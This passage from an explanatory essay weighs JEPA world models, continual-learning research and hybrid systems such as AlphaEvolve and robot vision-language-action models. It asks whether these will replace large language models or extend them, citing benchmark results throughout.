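a* = argmin ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖

The search starts with random action sequences. The predictor estimates where each would lead, and the software keeps the best ones and samples new sequences near them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and repeats the search. The main attraction of this design is that it needs no task-specific training.

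A JEPA predicts several steps ahead by feeding its predictor's output back in, as an LLM does when it writes, so errors accumulate in both. Assran and colleagues list this as a limitation. Observing the world again after each action limits these errors, just as running a program lets a coding agent find its mistakes. LeCun's calculation about compounding errors is therefore no reason to prefer either design.

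### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

The encoder of V-JEPA 2 has up to a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues tested the complete system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot training videos, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, after training Octo further on the same collection of robot data.

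| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are good results for a system that had never operated in either room, but the rates are rough. The model did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, which may only reflect the small number of attempts.

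The experimenters also helped the system. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. For picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the software switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. Without these pictures, the planner would have to search through long sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With only ten options per step, the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task allow 10¹⁸ plans. LeCun's proposed solution is a hierarchy of models, in which higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead.

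V-JEPA 2 also predicts what people will do. In a test on cooking videos, it predicted the next action one second in advance. The correct action was among its five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a language model and had eight billion parameters. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when it predicted further ahead.

### Smaller and faster models in 2026

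LeWorldModel, on which LeCun and Balestriero also worked, has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. It did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and it also lost at the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect SIGReg hurt its performance on the two-room task, since SIGReg forces the embeddings to spread out over many dimensions even when the world has only a few.

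Maes and colleagues also measured the model's surprise, the gap between the predicted and the actual next state. When an object jumped to a random place, surprise rose sharply in all three environments. When an object changed color, the rise was small and not statistically significant. LeCun hopes JEPA will produce models like this, which track where things are and largely ignore how they look. But the model also loses some useful detail. When they turned the predicted embeddings back into images, the general scene was right but the exact angle of the gripper was not.

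Progress in 2026 has been greater in planning speed than in success rate. *UniJEPA* (2026) lists planning success rates between 68.9% and 75.8% for four models of this kind, including V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and UniJEPA itself, but the fastest plans six times as fast as the slowest. In January, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) described the earlier planning results as "promising yet still limited". Maes and colleagues say planning is still restricted to short horizons. One attempt to extend the horizon is *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), in which each action in the plan is a whole robot skill instead of a small movement.

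### The text model of October 2026

On October 29, Randall Balestriero and LeCun released *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). They report that a text model with 109 million parameters agreed more closely with vision models about which things are similar than LLMs with up to 72 billion parameters did. Many people took the paper as a victory over LLMs. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*, quotes an AI influencer who announced that LeCun had been right.

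The test uses 1,024 images with captions. A vision model, DINOv2, converts each image into an embedding, and the text model does the same for each caption. The software then finds the ten other images closest to each image and the ten other captions closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

| Text model | Parameters | Agreement with DINOv2 |
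|---|---|---|
| JEPA, trained on different texts about the same image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, trained on two altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

On average, the JEPA shared 1.8 of ten neighbors with the vision model, and the best LLM shared 1.5. Both LLMs date from 2024.

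The JEPA learned from the texts accompanying 940 million web images, without seeing the images. Training pulled the embeddings of different texts about the same image together, while SIGReg kept the embeddings as a whole spread out. Because such texts describe the same scene in different words, the encoder learns to keep the scene and drop the wording. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, encoders trained this way on different kinds of data learn the same embeddings, apart from a rotation. They also show that next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a document and its continuation. Those two parts share the author's style as well as the subject, so training encourages the network to represent style too.

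The comparison on identical texts is the strongest part of the paper. With a network of the same size, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the agreement that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, and it used about a fourteenth as many tokens. For learning what a text says about a visible scene, pairing descriptions is much more efficient than predicting the next word.

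The JEPA's lead over the large LLMs is less secure. Its score of 0.184 is an average of three training runs. A fourth run with a different weight on SIGReg reached only 0.121, and Balestriero and LeCun chose the weight for the later runs after seeing that result. All four runs together still average 0.168, above every LLM they tested. A bigger concern is that a captioning program, which was built on an LLM and took the images as input, wrote two of the three texts for each image. Much of the JEPA's advantage came from these captions, although the JEPA itself was given no images. In an experiment with a smaller model and fewer images, replacing the captions with a paraphrase of the original web text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060.

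Even a perfect score would not amount to general ability. The test rewards a text model for discarding whatever an image cannot show, including tone and wording, which a model for legal work or programming would need. The JEPA also can't write, since it only turns text into an embedding. When Balestriero and LeCun used their method to caption photographs, a language model produced the words. In their best version, that model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They report only one general test of text alone, which is judging how similar two sentences are. A smaller version of the JEPA reached a correlation of 0.632 with human judgments, compared with 0.352 for a very small LLM and 0.834 for a specialized sentence encoder.

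The text model is not a world model in LeCun's sense either. It doesn't represent actions, and it has no predictor because training compares the two embeddings directly. Balestriero and LeCun say their theory does not cover the action-conditioned models that robots use.

### World models that generate scenes

Other companies build world models that produce images. Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments that a user can move around in, and each new view depends on what the user does. Demonstrations of World Labs' Marble platform range from explorable game environments to film effects and robotics, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. People can use these scenes directly, for instance to play in or to film, which they can't do with a JEPA's embeddings.

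Planning by generating images takes a lot of computing time. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to the same robot arm. With the same search method, Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. V-JEPA 2 was also more successful, placing the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never placed either. Other engineers might have got better results from Cosmos, because Assran and colleagues favored the other design and were, as far as they knew, the first to try controlling a robot with Cosmos.

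Speed matters less if the generator is needed only during training. Maes and colleagues explain that a program can practice inside the generated world until it has learned how to act, and then act without the world model. Dreamer 4 uses this method for Minecraft. Genie and similar models could likewise supply practice environments for LLM-based agents, which would make scene generators a way of improving LLMs.

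### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris to develop world models. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs says it wants to build controllable, safe systems that understand the real world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan. It names industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as applications, and promises open publications and open-source software.

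In June the front page of that website presented no model or test results. In September Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models and had earlier worked on V-JEPA 2, described the company as being in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat. The October paper on text lists the company as an affiliation for both authors and links to code and a demonstration. The robot results came from Meta, and LeWorldModel came from universities and Samsung. Neither the money nor the October paper is evidence for or against AMI Labs having a general system.

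### Whether the present approach can learn physics

Defenders of the present approach can accept that predicting pixels is wasteful and still expect it to work, because a network that predicted video well enough would have to represent how objects move. Developers already train LLMs on images and video, and they can reduce the waste by compressing frames before the network predicts them. In the small planetary experiments, prediction alone had not guaranteed that a transformer would represent the gravitational force, but one did after Liu and colleagues changed its inputs.

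The comparison with Cosmos is evidence for LeCun's view, since Cosmos was trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2, and still failed at most of the tasks. But this single comparison, with a generator from early 2025, shows only that Cosmos planned poorly in the time available. It doesn't show how much physics Cosmos had learned.

JEPA has difficulty with uncertain futures because its usual predictor outputs a single embedding. If a glass near the edge of a table may or may not fall, the predictor can output a compromise between the two outcomes, or the encoder can learn to leave out the difference because it is unpredictable. Neither helps a robot decide whether to reach for the glass. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures, but researchers have so far tested it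 only in theory and on toy problems. Generative models handle this case more naturally because they can produce one sample in which the glass falls and another in which it does not.

The two approaches can also be combined by using JEPA to improve a language model's vision. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and the resulting system set records for systems with eight billion parameters. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that others have put JEPA embeddings into robot models built on language models.

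### Tasks where language models are strong

None of these JEPA papers reports a result in mathematics, programming, conversation or office work. Their comparisons with LLMs cover agreement with vision models, sentence similarity and anticipating actions in kitchens. On this evidence, JEPA is a strong candidate for robot control and visual understanding, but not yet a competitor in the work most people use LLMs for.

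More computing power might not be enough to change this, because the planner also needs a way to measure success. A robot can compare its predicted state with a picture of a cup in the right place, but nobody can supply the embedding of a proof before someone has found the proof, or of a good research plan before someone has written the plan. For such tasks, a JEPA would need another way to score predicted results, such as a proof-checker or a network trained on human judgments. LLM developers already use both, and they have the same problem wherever no reliable score exists.

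## Learning after training

Changing what a network predicts would not let it keep learning once it is in use. When V-JEPA 2 plans a robot's movements, its weights stay fixed, like those of an LLM during a conversation. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience during use, without a separate training run, and both critics and builders of LLMs name its absence as a gap. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and said nobody would solve it within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Amodei said it might be easier than it seems, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

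### An employee's first six months

Suppose a firm hires an accountant. In her first week she has to ask about everything. After six months she knows which clients pay late, which manager wants the summary first, and which odd-looking entries are harmless. Nobody gave her a list of these things, and she no longer has to look them up.

A language model that a firm restarts every morning may know far more accounting than a new employee, but it starts each day with the same weights. Whatever it worked out about the firm is lost unless software puts it back into the context, the text the model reads before it answers. After six months, the model has a folder of notes. The notes can record that a client always pays in March, but it is less clear that they can replace the employee's sense that an entry looks wrong, which she might struggle to put into words.

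*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, describes both kinds of learning in one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the surrounding software stores, e for new experience, and U for the rule that turns experience into changes. In an agent with fixed weights, only s changes. Researchers disagree about whether changing s alone is enough and, if it isn't, whether anyone can change θ during use without doing damage.

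### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to go on training the model on each day's work. But researchers found in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task after another can lose the earlier ones, because all of them share the same weights. This is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes a training step on task B, with step size η:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_B(θ)

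For a small step, the loss on task A changes by approximately

L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

If the gradients for A and B point in similar directions, training on B also improves performance on A. If they point in opposing directions, the loss on A rises, and no later step corrects it because training no longer includes examples of A. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing all subjects together. An agent at work can't choose the mixture and may get a month of tax returns followed by a month of audits.

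Researchers have several partial remedies. They can mix old examples into the new training, which requires keeping the old data and training on it again. They can penalize changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, but this leaves less room for new learning. They can also freeze the network and train a small set of extra weights for each new task, but then they need a way to choose the right set. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers have no reliable way to undo an update that went wrong. A provider would also need separate weights for each customer, or one firm's confidential details could appear in another's answers.

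### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks such repairs will never be enough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he argues that LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. His evidence that such a core can exist is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes regards the cortex as a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah had needed. Someone who has never operated a remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within hours, without anybody redesigning the brain. Byrnes expects "brain-like AGI" to work the same way, with one program that can teach itself any job, and to need far less computing power than LLMs.

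Byrnes also points out that the brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome. This is weaker support than it seems, because the program that builds and trains a transformer is short too. Its billions of weights come from training, much as the brain's connections come partly from experience. The more important difference is that the brain keeps learning for life, while an LLM's training stops before release. The cortex proves that a physical system can learn like this, but not that only one kind of algorithm can. We also can't simply copy the cortex, since he acknowledges that dozens of theories of how it works contradict each other and that the simulations built on them are toys.

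Skeptics ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. One of his comparisons was the Riemann hypothesis, which might have had an elegant proof that everyone had missed. An LLM has since helped to prove it, in 17 million lines. This strengthens another objection he considered, that LLM agents will find the next design themselves. He expected them to be no more than useful research tools. But if they did find it, the new design could still replace LLMs.

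In June 2026 Byrnes revised his position in a note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He regrets using the word "plateau", because LLMs may keep improving at some things, as chess engines do, and still always be bad at others that matter more. This version fits LLMs' mathematical results in 2026 better, but it is harder to test, because no LLM success counts against it unless he names the missing abilities beforehand. In 2025 he did name one, which was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. The AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 suggests that agents are still far from this.

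### Whether a model can learn to learn by imitation

In a 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that an LLM can't pick up the ability to keep learning by imitating the many records of people learning in its training text. He imagines a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps, and a transformer trained to imitate the whole record of its learning. Because the transformer's weights are fixed after training, it would have to reproduce through its internal activity alone what the program did by repeatedly changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that the transformer would copy the strategies it had seen but never go beyond them.

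Some researchers report transformers that learn to learn from such records. Byrnes objects that they confuse learning what the original program discovered with learning how to discover it. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding a video-game opponent's weak point, you can then beat that opponent in five minutes, but you haven't learned how to find weak points yourself. He suggests ending the training records before the original program stops improving, then checking whether the imitator improves past that point. A commenter who offered a paper as a counterexample conceded, after looking at its graph again, that the paper did not show this.

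In Byrnes's best-known example, developers remove everything about linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put textbooks on the subject into its context and ask questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the computation for each token passes only once, from bottom to top, through a fixed number of layers. The model would have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication before it could understand eigenvectors, and it would run out of layers. For the next token, it would start over and process the books "with fresh eyes". By contrast, a student who spends weeks on the same books changes her brain as she reads.

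His critics reply that the model can write down what it has understood. If it explains matrices in well-chosen words, its lower layers can start from that explanation the next time. A network of L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to T × L steps in sequence, instead of L. Byrnes answers that the model must still make sense of the explanation in a single pass, as it would with another page of a textbook.

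The disagreement is about how much a model can pass to itself in words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), far less than the internal state that produced it. A long explanation carries more, but only in a form that the model can already interpret with its fixed weights. Nobody has run the experiment, but the notation GPT-6 Astra invented in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can form and use some new concepts within one context, though these were much simpler than linear algebra.

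Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. He says that a program that collected new data and kept training on it would be outside the scope of the post. But in the discussion, he predicted that LLMs would never get useful new concepts into their weights by training on their own output. When asked why, he declined to argue the point and said time would tell.

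### Sutton and Silver on experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also want agents that never stop learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the supply of useful human data is running out and that it can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They propose agents that have one continuous stream of experience lasting years and learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

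The rewards should come from those results, not from a person's opinion of the action in advance. For instance, a health assistant could learn from changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep. If experts only rate its advice beforehand, it can't discover better advice that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton add that a system trained 300 years ago on the best human reasoning would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and that getting further took experiments. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checker.

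The essay does not require a new design, though it can be read as a case against LLMs. Silver and Sutton think that today's technology is a strong enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms, and in a footnote they count adaptation within the context as learning, alongside changes to the weights. Developers already train LLMs on checked attempts of this kind, but the models still lack learning that continues after release. The accountant's case shows one difficulty with such learning. If an auditor finds a mistake a year later, the agent gets a single signal about thousands of decisions, and it is hard to tell which one to change.

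Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The lab aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

### Longer context, notes and retraining

The simplest way to give an LLM a memory is to keep everything in the context. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a teacher says about ten million tokens in a year, so six months of spoken work might fit into five million. But standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a context 50 times as long needs about 2,500 times as many comparisons, unless designers find approximations that need less computation.

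Notes take less space. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that repairs a program, gets feedback, rewrites a short description of the skill it used, and stores the description for similar repairs. People can read such a note and delete it if it is wrong, which is much harder with a change to the weights. The agent still has to decide which tasks each skill applies to. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that the published gains come mostly from tests in which the type of task doesn't change.

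Developers can also train a new version of the model every month on records of its work. Successive versions can then learn from millions of users at once, which no employee can do, even though each version stays fixed once trained. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it is continual learning. The objection is convincing for the accountant, because monthly retraining could teach a model what accountants in general learn on the job but would do little to teach it the habits of one firm's clients. Those habits appear in few records, and the firm may not want to share them.

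### Self-distillation

Updating the weights for each user or task would close that gap if it didn't cause forgetting. The usual way to teach a model from examples is to train it to reproduce an expert's answers. This can pull the model far from its earlier behavior. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student:

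1. *The student answers.* The model receives a question x and writes its own answer y.
2. *The teacher reads an example.* A copy of the model receives the same question together with an expert's demonstration c.
3. *The teacher grades each token.* The software computes the probabilities that the teacher would have given to every possible token at each point in the student's answer.
4. *The student moves closer.* Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

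L(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) × log [p_θ(y | x) / p(y | x, c)]

The teacher's weights are a slowly updated running average of the student's, much like those of the target encoder in V-JEPA 2. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results when they swapped the two distributions in the formula.

The method depends on the model's ability to use an example it has just read. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when shown a suitable demonstration. The model shown the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, also stayed fairly close to its original behavior. Its divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained in the usual way to copy the demonstrations.

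In the main test of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, using tools and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary training its performance on each skill dropped once it started on the next. Three skills are far fewer than an employee learns in six months, and each one required a set of expert demonstrations.

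Self-distillation does not settle the dispute with Byrnes. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context, it has no understanding to distill into its weights. But it could study one chapter at a time, training on each before reading the next, so that it would already have learned about matrices when it reached the chapter on eigenvectors. Another commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a cycle of this kind, first learning in context and then training on the result.

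### Context against weight updates

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared the two routes directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. For the context route, the software kept records of successful attempts until the allotted space was full.

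For the weight route, the model made 16 attempts at a time, and each attempt i received an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₁₆)/16

Reinforcement learning then favored the better-than-average attempts, changing only a small set of added weights.

| Success rate | Code repository | App tasks | Simulated laboratory | Database repair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
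| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weight updates | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Earlier attempts in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Rereading old attempts raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points, two and a half times as much as updating the weights. Doing both added only two more points, not much more than the uncertainty of the averages. The database was the only environment where weight updates alone did slightly better than rereading. Its series of tasks was also about twice as long as the others, so weight updates may catch up with more experience.

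The two routes also changed the agent's behavior differently. With old attempts in its context, the agent wasted less time looking up what it had already found, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. In the last database task of one run, the agent submitted an answer without querying the database in all 16 attempts. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking across the database tasks.

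Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried a close variant of Shenfeld's self-distillation method, in which the teacher sees one of the agent's own successful attempts, or feedback if there is none, instead of an expert's demonstration. Used alone, it gave an average success rate of 27.1%, lower than with no learning at all. Good demonstrations may therefore be a large part of why Shenfeld's method worked. None of these runs switched between environments, so they provide little evidence about forgetting.

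### The state of the problem in late 2026

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, is closer to the accountant's situation. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job, and an agent had to pass each assignment to receive the next. The agents could keep notes, but their weights stayed fixed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of software and model. It passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with one chance to revise each failed submission after feedback.

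These figures understate the agent's performance because one failure ends a series. The agent passed 286 of the 600 assignments and finished 28 series. It failed once in each of the other 92, so it passed about 76% of the 378 assignments it reached. The score also doesn't separate learning from ability, since an agent may fail a later assignment because it forgot something or because the assignment is hard. The second attempt is a better measure of learning from feedback, and it raised the completion rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

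Douglas's forecast has not come true in published work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, also from October, states that agents cannot yet reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Every route has had partial successes, though, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* sets out what a real solution would have to do beyond memorizing facts, including dropping outdated beliefs, combining new facts with old knowledge, and using a fact without being asked for it.

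### Which solutions would replace LLMs

| Solution | What changes during use | Outcome for LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context or written notes | Stored text | Improved LLM |
| Frequent retraining | Nothing until the next version | Improved LLM |
| Self-distillation or reinforcement learning on the job | Some or all weights | Improved LLM |
| A language model on a new design with several levels of memory | Parts of the network, at different speeds | Improved LLM, but possibly the end of the transformer |
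| Byrnes's brain-like AGI, or an agent trained from the start on its own experience | The whole system, continuously | Replacement |

The first three would support continuation, because the system would still begin as a network trained to predict text. The fourth is a borderline case. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents such a model, called Hope, and compares it with transformers on language tasks. Hope is still an LLM, since a model counts as one because of its training on text, not its network design. Users might not notice the change, but a company that had built its software and chips around transformers would.

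An agent that learned everything from its own experience would replace LLMs only if it could do without the knowledge people have already written down. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton use as an example, did not learn everything from its own experience. If an agent learned from experience but still consulted an LLM, the LLM would remain in use as a component.

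## Language models as one part of a general system

Demis Hassabis is the best-known supporter of the component outcome. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). In his January interview with Kantrowitz, he was certain that large foundation models would be part of the final system, but unsure whether they would be its only component. He expects one or two further breakthroughs, but these would not settle the question, because developers could build them into the model itself. A way of safely updating the weights during use, for example, would leave the model as the only component.

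A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term covers LLMs and other models, such as Google's video generator Veo. Hassabis's certainty extends to language models mainly because he expects the different kinds of foundation model to merge. Google built its Gemini models to handle text, images and video from the start, and he wants to combine all of these in one model.

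Hassabis's later statements fit the January position but put more weight on vision. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he calls foundation models the "backbone" of any future AGI and leaves open whether making them larger will be enough. In May he said that AI systems would almost certainly need to plan in images as well as text tokens, according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*. In June he doubted that models which improve themselves only through text and code could reach AGI, according to 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). By October he had moved his AGI forecast up to 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), though the earlier date isn't evidence of what the system will consist of.

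### AlphaEvolve

Hassabis gives AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as one example of a hybrid. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search. A neural network learned which moves were plausible, and a conventional program searched ahead only along those moves. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, works in a similar way. An LLM proposes computer programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them.

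The Zarankiewicz problem is a good illustration. In its simplest form, it asks how many ones fit into a grid of zeros and ones if no two rows and two columns may cross in four ones. For a grid of three by three, the answer is six. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve to harder cases. The general procedure, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also describes, has five steps:

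1. *Set the task.* A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator. For the grid, the evaluator could count the ones and give a score of zero if it finds the forbidden pattern.
2. *Choose the parents.* The software takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. *Propose a change.* The LLM reads the prompt and writes a modified program.
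4. *Run and score.* The software runs the new program, and the evaluator scores the result.
5. *Select.* The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database can hold several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other idea. The LLM's weights stay fixed throughout.

Google uses AlphaEvolve's results in its own operations. Google Cloud reports that a better task-scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so that piece must have taken up only about 4 or 5% of the training time. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that AlphaEvolve also beat a 56-year-old record for matrix multiplication. It found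 a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

Evolutionary programming is decades older than LLMs, so researchers can measure what an LLM adds by replacing it with the older method. That method swaps a randomly chosen part of a formula or program for another random part. The result can be valid but is seldom useful, whereas an LLM's changes can take some account of what each term does. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system that searches for formulas that fit data. When its developers replaced the LLM's changes with random ones, average accuracy over five runs fell on both datasets they tried. The original AlphaEvolve paper, by Novikov and colleagues (2025), reports a milder test, in which using only a small LLM gave worse results on two mathematical problems. Keeping the LLM but removing the evolutionary loop also gave worse results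 on both problems.

The particular LLM seems to matter less. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that can run on freely available models and that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. LLMs also have a weakness in this role, which is that their changes tend to push programs toward particular structures (*Mutation Without Variation*, 2026). This is one reason developers add measures to preserve variety.

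AlphaEvolve supports a weak form of the component view. The evaluator is usually ordinary software, and people do much of the work of getting it right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out what to reward. The LLM is the only part of AlphaEvolve that has learned anything general. Most people would describe a general system like this as an LLM with good tools.

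### Robot models built on language models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It has a second learned part in addition to the language model. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, released one called π₀ in October 2024. Its backbone is PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters that combines an image encoder with a language model and had already learned from images and text on the web. A new module with 300 million parameters, called the action expert, produces the movements (Black, Brown, Driess and colleagues, *π₀*, 2024).

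1. *Read the scene.* The backbone processes the camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".
2. *Start from noise.* The action expert receives random numbers in place of the next 50 movements.
3. *Refine the movements.* The action expert draws on the backbone's internal representations and the positions of the robot's joints. In ten steps, it turns the random numbers into a smooth series of movements.
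4. *Act and repeat.* The robot carries out some or all of these movements, and the model runs again on new images.

To train the action expert, the developers take a recorded series of movements A, mix it with random noise ε, and have the network predict the direction from the noise to the recording:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1

L(θ) = average of ‖v_θ(A_τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Here o stands for the images, the instruction and the joint positions. Because each run starts from different noise, the model can produce one of several good movements instead of averaging them. It can also control a robot at up to 50 movements per second, which is hard for a model that generates each movement as a series of tokens.

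After training on about 10,000 hours of robot data, π₀ could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A successor, π₀.₅, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It first generates a short text instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out.

The clearest figures on what the pretrained backbone contributes come from RT-2, an earlier Google DeepMind model that outputs its movements as tokens and has no separate action module. Brohan, Brown, Carbajal and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of the model on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

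| Version of RT-2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, robot data only | 9% |
| 5 billion, pretrained on images and text, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion, pretrained, then robot and web data together | 44% |
| 55 billion, pretrained, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion, pretrained, then robot and web data together | 63% |

Without pretraining, the smaller model lost almost four fifths of its success rate. But the comparison removes images and text together, so part of the loss may have little to do with language. V-JEPA 2 could usually place a cup without any language model, as long as its users showed it pictures of the goal. Without language, a robot clearly loses the ability to act on a request that nobody has illustrated. RT-2 could pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, although its robot data had not taught it what "extinct" means.

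Black and colleagues also compared π₀ with a smaller version that had no pretrained backbone, and the full model followed instructions much better. The smaller version had 470 million parameters and the full one 3.3 billion, so size may explain part of the difference.

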